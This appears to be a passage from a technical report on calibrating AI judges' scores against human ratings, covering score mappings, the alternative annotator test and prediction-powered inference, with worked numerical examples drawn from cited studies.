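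A teacher who already has a pile of good essays can't spread out their scores by setting new tasks, but stricter criteria might help if the rater applies them. *PanCanBench* (2026) scored 22 AI models' answers about pancreatic cancer with two sets of criteria, one written by AI and one curated by humans. The best model reached 95.2% with the AI-written criteria. Scores averaged 17.9 points lower with the human-curated criteria, but 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests AI judges on university-level proofs, a stricter rubric barely lowered the scores, and one judge still gave Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs an average of 0.95 out of 1.

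Splitting a criterion can reveal differences that a single score hides. Popov's professional translators gave the human translation 80.8 for accuracy, lower than two AI systems, and 87.1 for fluency, higher than every system.

An anchor better than current work can define the top of the scale, so that today's best answers no longer earn a 10. Human work used to provide this anchor, but often it no longer can. At WMT25, the human translation was among the statistically best in only six of 15 language pairs. Even the top system often scored below 90, yet for most passages at least one system produced a translation that scored 90 or more. This suggests that the best of many outputs for each passage could serve as anchors that are better, on the whole, than any single system's work. New raters would have to rescore them, because some of the highest scores will have been due to luck.

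### Finer scores

Smaller steps can separate tied answers only below the top of the scale, and only if the rater perceives a difference. If the lenient rater in the example could use tenths of a point, the best two answers would still both get a 10. In the dialogue tests by Choi and colleagues, going beyond five points had no consistent benefit.

With AI judges, a project can also get finer scores from a coarse scale. Before printing a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible one. Weighting the scores by these probabilities gives an expected score:

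expected score = Σ score × probability of that score

| | Chance of 8 | Chance of 9 | Chance of 10 | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10% | 30% | 60% | 10 | 9.5 |
| Answer B | 0% | 5% | 95% | 10 | 9.95 |

These answers would usually get the same printed score, but their expected scores differ. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) proposes using such information from inside the judge because printed scores often fail to distinguish better answers from worse ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the answer known to be better a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%.

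When a provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, averaging repeated scores at a temperature of 1 estimates the same quantity. Ten scores for each answer in the table would give a difference of 0.45 with a standard error of about 0.22. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* averaged 64 scores for its GPT-OSS judges, and that many for each answer here would reduce the standard error to about 0.09.

Expected scores still can't exceed 10, and they still reflect the judge's severity. They also depend on the judge's confidence, so an answer may get a lower expected score because it is worse or because its unusual method makes the judge less certain. If the judge assigns nearly all the probability to 10 for two answers, their expected scores will be almost the same.

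### Comparisons with fixed references

A comparison has no top score, so it can rank two answers that would both get a 10. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an essay-scoring study in which comparing pairs of essays raised Llama 3.1 8B's weighted kappa with human grades from .021 to .633.

In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, physicians rated the medical correctness of answers from several sources. The averages bunched between 1.23 and 1.98 on a scale where lower is better. When the physicians ranked the sources by overall impression, they put Gemini 2.5 Pro first 63% of the time and Google Search last 57%. The ranking may reflect the answers' empathy and clarity instead of their correctness, since the ratings for those qualities also differed between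 sources.

Comparisons alone give no absolute level. In the standard model,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality of A − quality of B))

How often one answer beats another depends only on the difference in their quality, so answers of quality 8, 9.5 and 11 would beat one another exactly as often as answers of quality 3, 4.5 and 6. If every AI system improved by the same amount in a year, their win rates against one another would not change. If all of them were unsafe, the best would still win most of its comparisons.

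Comparing answers with a fixed reference answer places them on an absolute scale, provided someone has judged the reference in absolute terms. If the reference is exactly at the pass mark, an answer that beats it 73% of the time is one logit above the pass mark.

Comparisons are not always more sensitive than absolute ratings. Minixhofer and colleagues had listeners rate each synthetic clip against a recording of a real person, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). A system called Vevo averaged +0.08, with a margin of 0.18, so the listeners' comparisons showed no difference from real speech. On the five-point scale, however, Vevo averaged 3.36, clearly below the recordings' 3.70.

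Raters can also see several pieces together and still give each an absolute score. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive ESA* with professional translators, who scored English-to-Japanese translations from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, with a written description of each range of scores. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and the average disagreement between raters from 20 points to 17. Scores still depended slightly on the other translations shown, since a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by about half a point on average. WMT (2026) planned to adopt contrastive human evaluation that year.

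A reference becomes less useful as the work improves. An answer that beats the reference every time has no finite quality estimate, just like one that gets the top score from every rater. A project then needs a stronger reference, and raters have to compare it with the old one often enough to estimate the difference in quality between them. The old reference must win some of those comparisons, or that difference will have no finite estimate either.

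## Mapping an AI judge's scores to a human standard

Schools and AI developers often already have a human scale with a pass mark or years of past scores. To use an AI judge on that scale, they need a mapping, a rule that converts each AI score to a score on the human scale. They estimate it from anchors that both the judge and human raters have scored. Most mappings need only the judge's scores, so they also work with commercial models.

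### The procedure

1. Specify the human standard: whose scores the mapping should match, and under which rubric.
2. Choose anchors from the kind of work the judge will score, covering the whole range of quality.
3. Have people score the anchors without seeing the AI scores, and run the judge with the prompt and settings it will use later.
4. Fit the mapping.
5. Test it on other work that humans have scored.
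6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 whenever the model, prompt, rubric or kind of work changes.

Whoever sets the standard must also specify whether it is one person's score or a panel's average. Suppose single human scores have a standard deviation of 1, and any two raters' scores correlate at 0.6. The averages of five raters then have a standard deviation of 0.82, because the raters' errors partly cancel. Mapping to panel averages therefore gives fewer very high and very low scores than mapping to one person's scores.

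*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) lists two assumptions behind any mapping from an AI judge's scores to a human standard. The anchors must represent the work that the judge will score later, and the judge and the human raters must not change in the meantime.

### Offset, equating and regression

Suppose human scores for the anchors average 5 and the AI judge's average 7. Both have a standard deviation (SD) of 1, and their correlation, r, is .5. The three simplest mappings are:

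mean offset: AI score + (human mean − AI mean)

linear equating: human mean + (human SD / AI SD) × (AI score − AI mean)

regression: human mean + r × (human SD / AI SD) × (AI score − AI mean)

| AI score | Mean offset | Linear equating | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

An AI score of 9 is two standard deviations above the judge's mean. Linear equating converts it to 7, the score two standard deviations above the human mean. Regression gives 6, the average human score for pieces the judge scored 9. Because of regression to the mean, that average is only one standard deviation above the human mean.

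The offset and linear equating give the same result here because the human and AI scores have equal standard deviations. If the AI judge's standard deviation were 0.5, the offset would convert an AI score of 8 to 6, while linear equating would convert it to 7.

Linear equating gives the same match in both directions, so an AI 9 converts to a human 7 and a human 7 converts back to an AI 9. Regression results depend on which score is being predicted, so an AI 9 predicts a human 6, but a human 6 predicts an AI 7.5. *Module 36 Scaling II* (2025), a teaching text on test scores, warns that people often confuse the two methods and quotes a work that describes linear equating as regression.

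*Module 10 Linking and Equating II* (2025) lists four classic requirements for equating, including that both tests measure the same ability and that their scores be interchangeable afterward. If an AI judge's scores correlate at only .5 with human scores, the two aren't interchangeable, even if their means and standard deviations match.

### Which mapping answers which question

Regression predicts the human score for a piece better than linear equating does. In the example, its typical error is √(1 − r²) = 0.87 points, compared with √(2 × (1 − r)) = 1 point for linear equating, which is no better than giving every piece a 5.

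Equating is better for estimating how many pieces humans would put at each level. The table shows the results for 1,000 pieces with a pass mark of 6, if the scores follow a normal distribution.

| | Pass | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores | 159 | | |
| Linear equating | 159 | 96 | 96 |
| Regression | 23 | 145 | 9 |

Regression makes fewer errors in total than equating but passes only 23 pieces, because it pulls uncertain scores toward the mean. A school that used it would report a sharp drop in its pass rate. Equating keeps the pass rate accurate, but human raters would fail 60% of the pieces it passes. For individual decisions, the school could instead choose a cut-off on the AI scale by weighing the harm of wrongly passing a piece against the harm of wrongly failing one.

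The choice of anchors affects linear equating and regression differently. A random sample contains few very good or very bad pieces, so a project may add pieces with extreme AI scores. Suppose this raises the standard deviation of the anchors' AI scores from 1 to 2. The human standard deviation rises only to 1.32, because three-quarters of the original variance in human scores is unrelated to the judge's scores. Linear equating then converts an AI 9 to 6.3 instead of 7. The regression line stays the same if the relationship between the scores is linear, but it would change if the project had picked the extra pieces by their human scores. Weighting each anchor by how common such pieces are in ordinary work corrects the equating.

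### Mappings that can bend

Suppose an AI judge and a group of humans score the same 100 anchors. Equipercentile mapping matches each AI score to the human score with the same percentile rank. It doesn't assume that the two sets of scores have a straight-line relationship.

| AI score | Number of anchors | Middle percentile | Human score at that percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
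| 8 | 40 | 50 | 5 |
| 9 | 30 | 85 | 6 |

The humans gave 10 anchors a 3, 20 a 4, 40 a 5, 20 a 6 and 10 a 7. The judge's top 30 anchors therefore correspond to human scores of both 6 and 7. Using the middle percentile turns all 30 into 6s and using the highest turns them all into 7s, so neither method separates the ten that deserve a 7 from the other twenty.

Equipercentile mapping needs more anchors than fitting a straight line does, because it estimates many points on a curve. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, a simulation of exam equating, found that a Rasch model and a new method based on odds worked best with up to 100 candidates per exam version. A smoothed equipercentile method was among the best only with 500 or more.

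Isotonic regression, the equivalent method for prediction, finds the curve that best predicts the human scores without ever falling as the AI score rises. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it with 330 expert scores to correct a panel of AI judges that was too strict. The correction raised the judges' scores, but also moved them closer together because the maximum was still 5.

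### A trial on Brazilian essays

Sunkavalli tried three mappings on the twelve judges' scores for the Brazilian essays. Each of 200 random trials used 100 anchor essays to fit the mappings and 400 other essays to test them. The table shows the average error across judges. It also shows the pass/fail errors for Nova Lite, one of the most severe judges, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000.

| Mapping | Typical error, in points | Wrongly failed by Nova Lite, % of all essays | Wrongly passed by Nova Lite, % of all essays |
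|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56 | 1 |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10 | 16 |
| Linear equating | 154 | 10 | 16 |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14 | 14 |

Most of the gain from the offset came with the first 10 anchors, which left an error of 167 points, compared with 162 for 30 anchors. But even with 100 anchors, 26% of Nova Lite's pass/fail decisions were wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges should make such decisions unaided.

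The difference between equating and regression explains the equipercentile result better than Sunkavalli's explanation, which is that the mapping overfitted to random quirks of the anchors. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' correlations with them average about .515. Given these values, matching the human spread should leave an error of about 177 points, however many anchors there are, and regression should leave about 154. These are almost exactly the figures for equipercentile mapping and "linear equating", respectively, so the method that the audit calls linear equating was probably regression.

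Giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of 180 points, the standard deviation of the human scores. That is less than the 191-point error from uncorrected AI scores, and the best mapping's error is only 14% lower. Equipercentile mapping is less accurate for individual essays, but it gives the right pass rate because as many essays wrongly pass as wrongly fail.

### Accuracy or the right spread?

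A larger comparison favors equipercentile mapping. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 methods on five collections of AI output with five-point human ratings. The main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models. A version of equipercentile mapping that updates after each new anchor ranked first. It cut the average error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 and raised exact matches with human scores from about 42% to 55%.

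The two results conflict less than they seem to. Subasic and colleagues based their ranking partly on how closely the distribution of mapped scores matches the human distribution, which is what equipercentile mapping is designed to achieve. They also measured the average size of the errors, whereas Sunkavalli squared them, which gives large errors more weight.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) shows how regression affects the spread of scores. AI judges rated how successful conversations between strangers were, and their ratings correlated at no more than .32 with the participants' own. Before any mapping, the distance between the AI and human distributions was 0.70. With 32 random anchors, regression raised it to 0.77, while matching the mean and standard deviation cut it to 0.51. Matching the lowest and highest scores raised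 it to 1.11, because that method relies on only two extreme scores. Choosing the 32 anchors carefully instead of at random improved mean-and-SD matching only slightly, to 0.48.

Züfle and colleagues published their 32 chosen anchors so that anyone can put a new judge on the same scale. On 200 phone-style conversations about flight bookings, mean-and-SD matching reduced the average distance between judges' score distributions from 1.44 to 0.29. This shows that the judges share a scale but not that their scores are accurate, since two judges scoring at random would also have similar distributions after the mapping. At picking which of two conversations handled the task better, most judges did no better than a rule that always picks the shorter one, which was right 65% of the time, while human raters were right 84% of the time.

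A mapping can therefore succeed at one goal and fail at another. Morandi distinguishes three goals: matching the human average, scoring individual pieces accurately, and matching the distribution of human scores. A rule that gives every piece the human mean achieves the first goal exactly but is useless for the other two.

Morandi also compared a straight line with a flexible neural network. With 100 anchors, the two had similar errors for individual pieces, but the line matched the distribution better. With 1,500, the network was better on every measure, and its average error was 0.32 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.36 for the line. However, the reference scores came from GPT-4, and the judge was simulated with a built-in curve that no straight line could fit. The trial shows that flexible mappings need many anchors, but it doesn't show that real judges have such curves.

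For simple mappings, 100 to 200 anchors seem to be enough. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping at 100 left the error about 9% above the lowest that a method reached, and stopping at 200 left it 5–6% above. Whether the anchors shared a rubric mattered more than how many there were. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every question has its own rubric. A project with several rubrics should therefore fit a mapping for each one. For a new rubric with only a few anchors, Morandi describes a model that also uses data from the other rubrics, pulling the new rubric's estimates toward their average.

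None of these mappings can make a judge better at telling good work from bad. If a higher AI score always gives a higher mapped score, the ranking of the pieces stays the same. In the tests by Subasic and colleagues, the median rank correlation with humans was .49 both before and after mapping.

### From categories to human judgments

van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, treat the judge's scores as separate categories instead of points on a line. They code each category as a list of zeros with a single one, and use least squares to find the matrix that best converts the AI lists into human ones. This amounts to a simple rule: replace each AI category with the human category that was most common among the anchors in it. On a medical safety task, for example, the models often labeled a question "non-serious" where a nurse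 chose "not medical". The mapping converted one label into the other, and Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the nurse rose from 6% to 80%.

With about 100 anchors per task, agreement rose by an average of 142% across 29 tasks and three models (Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B). A few tasks where agreement started very low dominate this average. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the mean gain was 117%, but the median was only about 7%, and agreement fell on four tasks.

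A mapping can also lose information even when it produces high agreement. On the fluency of summaries, agreement rose from under 5% to about 80% for all three models. The models would reach such similar results if the mapping gave nearly every summary the most common human score. The mapped scores would then often match the human scores but would hardly distinguish one summary from another.

### Asking more questions

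Asking the judge about several qualities can also improve on a single score. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer nine questions about conversations with a technical help system. One asked about the user's overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 4, and the others covered qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness. A small neural network, called the calibration network, uses the probability the model gave to each answer to predict how a particular person would rate the conversation. Some of its weights are shared across all human raters, while others are specific to each rater and capture that person's tastes and how they use the scale.

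The researchers trained the network on 741 human ratings of simulated conversations, then tested it on 223 real ones.

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's own expected score | 0.90 |
| The same average for every conversation | 0.82 |
| Network with the overall question only | 0.78 |
| Network with all nine questions, no weights for individual raters | 0.60 |
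| Full network | 0.42 |

The table suggests that the extra questions and the individual weights both help a great deal, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the errors don't fit the correlations in the same paper. On the simulated conversations, giving every conversation the average rating also had an error of 0.82, and the full network's predictions correlated at .40 with the human ratings. Predictions with that correlation can't have an error below about 0.75, yet the reported error is 0.40. Hashemi and colleagues may have calculated the error and the correlation in different ways.

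### Modeling what the judge values differently

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a model called Bridge that states how the judge's view of a piece departs from the human one:

judge's latent score = β × human latent score + γ × features of the answer

The features can include length, sentiment or formatting. Humans and the judge also have separate thresholds for turning latent scores into ratings. Because nobody can observe the latent scores directly, the researchers fit the model in three steps:

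1. Find how likely the judge is to give each possible score, from the probabilities inside the model or from 50 repeated scores.
2. Convert these probabilities into a latent score for each answer.
3. Predict the human ratings from the judge's latent scores and the features.

For example, GPT-4.1 had a γ of −0.39 for length on BiGGen Bench. Suppose β is 1, and the judge gives two answers a latent score of 1. If one has average length and the other is one standard deviation longer, Bridge estimates their human latent scores as 1 and 1.39. A mapping based only on the judge's scores would treat them as equal. Bridge can therefore change the order of the answers as well as the scale.

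All six judges in the study, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, gave less weight to length than humans did. In a second data set of comparisons between chatbot answers, they also gave less weight to creativity. These are associations, so humans may have preferred something else that longer answers tended to contain. β is also hard to interpret because the equation has no error term for disagreements that the features don't explain, and these disagreements raise the estimate of β.

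With 20 to 320 human ratings, Bridge predicted human scores better than the judges' raw probabilities did, and at least as well as ordinary logistic regression. Bridge achieved most of this improvement without using any features, so it is mainly useful for finding out why a judge differs from humans. Like regression, it predicts likely human ratings and doesn't aim to reproduce their spread.

### Calibrating inside the judge

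A project can also use its human scores to change how the judge rates each piece. This could improve the judge's ranking of the pieces, which a simple mapping can't do.

The evidence for putting scored examples in the prompt is mixed. van den Burg and colleagues found that examples raised or lowered average agreement by only about 1%, while adding a mapping still brought large gains. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 80 examples and saw only slight improvement. But *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), a study of biology answers, found that ten examples, half positive and half negative, worked better than two to eight. It then used ten with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Examples may help more when the judge checks an answer for a specific point than when it gives an overall impression.

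Rewriting the rubric has given better results. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), language models repeatedly revised a rubric to bring their scores closer to human ones. This improved agreement on two collections of essays, and a rubric that started out minimal could end up better than a detailed one written by human experts. The method used 200 scored essays, about as many as a good mapping needs.

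Training can work with a similar number of graded examples, but less reliably. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini on about 150 graded short answers, which raised its F1 score, a measure of correct classification, from 0.68 to 0.73. The same approach worked less well with Llama 3.1 8B.

These methods still need a mapping, because a judge with a better rubric can still be too strict. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) combines such a method with a mapping. The judge first scores several traits using evidence from the text. A regression then combines the trait scores into one number, and equipercentile mapping adjusts these numbers to match the distribution of human scores. The regression can improve the ranking of the pieces but narrows the spread of scores, which the mapping restores. This approach requires separate sets of human-scored work for revising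 the judge, fitting the mapping and testing the result. If the same pieces are used for all three, the test will overstate how well the judge's scores match human scores.

### Keeping the mapping current

A mapping stops working when the judge changes, so a project should rescore some anchors after every update and at regular intervals. Sunkavalli tested how many anchors are needed by comparing the scores that old and new versions of a judge gave the same essays. With 20 essays, this comparison had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version shifts. The smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays. Tracking weighted kappa instead was less sensitive, with a 77% chance of detecting Claude Sonnet's 133-point drop using 20 essays.

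Fitting a new mapping for each version of the judge solves most of the problem. With 100 anchors per version, the false 133-point drop shrank to 0.1 points on average, although a single refit would typically be off by 6.6 points. The project should keep the old version's anchor scores, because the provider may withdraw the model, as happened to Claude Sonnet 4 during the audit. A new rubric also requires a new mapping. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones, severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 human standard deviations, depending on the judge.

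Anchors can also leak into a model's training data. Suppose a judge scores new work 2 points too high but has learned the human scores for the anchors and repeats them. Its anchor scores will match the human scores, so the mapping will make no correction, and the judge's scores for new work will stay 2 points too high. Published anchors, such as the 32 conversations, are especially likely to leak.

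Sunkavalli checked for leaks by giving each judge the first 150 words of an essay and measuring how closely the judge's continuation matched the real text. The test flagged none of the 22 combinations of judge and essay collection. It is a weak test, as Sunkavalli acknowledges, and a model might learn an essay's score without memorizing its wording. Keeping the anchors private and regularly replacing some of them is safer, as long as enough old ones remain to link the new set to the old.

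The human standard can drift too. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* presents evidence from two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, that respondents use the same scale differently from year to year. Someone whose life is improving may give the same score every year because their idea of a 7 has changed. Teachers could similarly raise their standard for a 7 as their students' essays improve.

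A project can detect such drift by mixing old anchors into the work its human raters currently score. If the raters now score the old anchors one point lower, fitting the mapping to their new scores would lower every AI score by a point. The project then has to choose between the original standard, which keeps scores comparable over time, and the current one, which makes the judge agree with today's raters.

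## How far AI ratings can replace human ratings

Mapping an AI judge's scores onto a human scale still requires people to score the anchors. How many other human ratings a project can give up depends on how it uses the AI ratings. They can take one person's place on a panel, supply most of the ratings behind an average, or become the standard that other ratings have to match, and each use needs different evidence.

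### One rater among several

Suppose three people score every essay in a competition and one of them leaves. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether an AI judge could fill the empty place:

1. Have at least three people and the AI judge score the same random sample of 50 to 100 pieces.
2. Set one person aside. For each piece, calculate how far that person's score is from the other people's scores, and how far the judge's score is from them. With numerical scores, the distance is the square root of the mean squared difference.
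3. Find the share of pieces on which the judge is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count toward both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost of human work.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a stricter significance limit to allow for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

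For example, three people give an essay 6, 7 and 8, and the AI judge gives it 7.

| Person set aside | Other people's scores | Person's distance | AI judge's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who gave 6 | 7 and 8 | 1.58 | 0.71 | AI judge |
| B, who gave 7 | 6 and 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |
| C, who gave 8 | 6 and 7 | 1.58 | 0.71 | AI judge |

The judge does well here because its score equals the average of the three. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge never loses a comparison if it always gives the average score.

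Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are trained raters and 0.1 if they are crowd workers, because expert time costs more. The choice of ε can decide whether the judge passes. Suppose a person is closer on 30 of 100 essays, the judge is closer on 25, and they tie on 45. Counting ties for both, the person's share is 75% and the judge's is 70%. If the figures are the same for all three people, the judge passes with an ε of 0.2 and fails with 0.1. A judge can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than a person. When Calderon and colleagues tried other values, almost every model they plotted passed with an ε above 0.3 and failed with one below 0.05, so a project team should fix ε before seeing the scores.

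The test used ten collections of human ratings and six models that are now out of date: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. Two of the tasks involved images, which only four of the models could process.

| Task | Human raters | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
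| Relationship between two words | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract pictures | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| Framing of climate articles | Trained raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Trained raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | Trained raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | Experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Choice between two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
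| Quality of news summaries | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

AI models passed in 14 of 22 attempts against crowd workers but only 2 of 18 against experts, despite the larger allowance for experts. The tasks also differed in other ways, so expertise may not fully explain the gap. In a smaller trial with three experts and 100 ratings, including four scored examples in the prompt was enough for three of the models to pass on the news summaries. Combining several models by majority vote brought no further improvement.

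Results also varied within a task. On skin lesions, the models passed on questions about color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. *LLMs instead of human judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), a wider comparison cited by Cong and colleagues, covers 20 language tasks. It also finds that an AI judge's reliability varies substantially with the data, the property it rates, the model and the kind of people who supplied the human ratings. An AI judge therefore needs to be tested on each criterion, even if it has passed on others.

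### What a pass leaves open

A judge can do well on this test without being able to tell good work from bad. On the news summaries, Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation with the human scores, .12, but it was at least as close as a person more often than any other model was. This is because people gave factual consistency the top score, 5, 89% of the time, and Mistral did so about as often, while the other models gave it a 5 only about 30% of the time.

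A program that gave every summary a 5 without reading it would do even better. If each person gives a 5 to 89% of the summaries, the program ties with that person on those. Even if the person is closer on all of the remaining 11%, the program is only 0.11 behind, which is close enough to pass with 100 summaries and an ε of 0.2. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to pieces with rare scores, which reduces the problem.

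Noisy human scores cause a similar problem even without a ceiling effect. If two people's scores have the same mean and spread but correlate at less than .5, giving every piece the mean score produces a smaller average squared difference from each person's scores than the two people have from each other. Human scores for prompt quality correlated at .41. It is safest to also check the judge's correlation with the human average.

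The test also covers replacing only one person on the panel, and a judge that could replace any one of three people can still be a poor replacement for all three. Suppose each rater's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. If three people's errors are independent, their average is typically off by 0.58 points. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate AI judge leaves this unchanged, provided the judge's errors are independent of theirs. The average of three AI judges whose errors correlate at .5 would typically be off by 0.82 points, and the average of three scores from a single judge that makes the same error each time would be off by a full point.

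### Most of the ratings behind an average

Someone who evaluates a chatbot often needs only the average quality of its replies. An AI judge can score thousands of them, but the judge's severity distorts the average. Prediction-powered inference corrects it with a small sample that people also score:

estimate = AI average for all replies + average of (human score − AI score) in the sample

Suppose an AI judge gives 10,000 replies an average score of 7.5. People score a random 100 of them and average 5.2, while the judge averages 7.6 on the same 100. People therefore score 2.4 points lower on average, so the estimated human average for all 10,000 replies is 7.5 − 2.4 = 5.1. This is slightly below 5.2 because the judge's higher average on the sample suggests that those 100 replies were a little better than the full set.

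If the judge were 1 point more lenient, the AI average would be 8.5 and the gap −3.4, and the estimate would still be 5.1. Bias in the judge therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but a judge whose scores correlate weakly with human scores can make it less precise. If human and AI scores have equal spreads and a correlation of r, the gap between them has 2 × (1 − r) times the variance of the human scores. If r is below .5, the project would get a more precise estimate from the 100 human scores alone.

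A weight on the AI scores, λ, removes this risk:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (AI average for all replies − AI average in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. With n human ratings and unlimited AI ratings, its variance is

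(σ_H² − 2λ × r × σ_H × σ_A + λ² × σ_A²) / n

where σ_H and σ_A are the standard deviations of the human and AI scores. This is smallest when λ = r × σ_H / σ_A, which is also the slope of the regression that maps AI scores to human ones. Substituting that value leaves

σ_H² × (1 − r²) / n

The average of n human ratings alone would have a variance of σ_H² / n, so adding the AI ratings makes each human rating count for 1 / (1 − r²) ratings. The table shows how many ratings 100 human ratings count for if the human and AI scores have the same spread.

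| Correlation between human and AI scores | Worth with λ = 1 | Worth with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| .3 | 71 | 110 |
| .5 | 100 | 133 |
| .7 | 167 | 196 |
| .9 | 500 | 526 |

Correlation ignores severity, but the human-scored sample corrects for that here. With the correlations of .47 to .56 that Sunkavalli found on the Brazilian essays, 100 human ratings combined with AI ratings would give an average as precise as 128 to 146 human ratings alone. The best AI judge would cut the standard error of the average from 18 points to 15 on the 1,000-point scale, which is a real improvement but far from enough to replace human raters.

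The gain is smaller when the number of AI ratings is limited. If humans rate n pieces and the AI judge alone rates N more, r² × N / (N + n) replaces r². At a correlation of .9, 100 human ratings and 1,000 pieces rated only by the judge are equivalent to 379 human ratings, compared with 526 if AI ratings were unlimited.

Very small human samples cause further problems because the project also has to estimate λ. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed scores, the method helps only if the correlation is above 1 / √(n − 2), which is .24 with 20 human ratings. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a planning rule of thumb that the number of human ratings a study needs falls by about r², and finds that the rule becomes noticeably less accurate below 20 ratings.

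The method makes no assumption about the AI judge's quality, but the pieces that people score must represent all the work. Suppose a judge scores short replies 1 point too high and long ones 3 points too high, and half of the replies are long. The true average gap is 2 points. If long replies make up 80% of the sample that people score, the estimated gap is 2.6 points and the corrected average is 0.6 points too low. Sending people only the cases that look doubtful causes the same kind of error, unless the analyst knows each piece's chance of selection and weights the scores accordingly.

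### Twice the data at most

An accurate AI judge can still save little human rating work if the system it rates is just as accurate. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and an AI judge that marks each answer right or wrong makes 100 mistakes. In the most useful case, the judge identifies all 100 wrong answers, and its mistakes are 100 right answers that it marks wrong. Only half of the 200 answers it marks wrong are then actually wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is .44, so each human rating counts for as much as 1.8 would without the judge.

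Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge's verdicts are correct at least half of the time, but no more often than the system gets its answers right, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and human ratings is at most .5. Adding AI ratings, however many, then improves the estimate no more than doubling the number of human ratings would. They also prove that no unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight on the AI ratings, if people score a random sample, every score marks an answer as either right or wrong, and the method doesn't model how scores depend on the individual question.

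The limit rises as the judge improves relative to the system. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, adding its ratings can make a set of human ratings as informative as one up to four times as large. Dorner and colleagues also prove a similar limit of two for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that an AI judge will reduce the number of human ratings needed. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are right, a judge that ignored the answers and marked a random 90% of them right would agree with the truth 82% of the time and get the average right. But its verdicts would be uncorrelated with the truth, so they couldn't make an estimate based on human ratings more precise.

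In experiments on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions and another of chatbot conversations, the possible gain from right-or-wrong verdicts stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge. All of these models are old, but the proof depends on whether the judge is better at judging than the system is at answering, not on which models people use.

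The judge is often more accurate than the system it evaluates. Checking an answer may be much easier than producing it, and a project may have enough data to train a specialized judge. Many companies also use cheaper, weaker models, which a leading model can judge well. The proof doesn't carry over to essays and other work scored on a longer scale, because "the judge is no more accurate than the system" has no obvious meaning there. The formula still applies, and a gain of more than a factor of two requires a correlation above .71.

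### Comparing systems, and choosing what people rate

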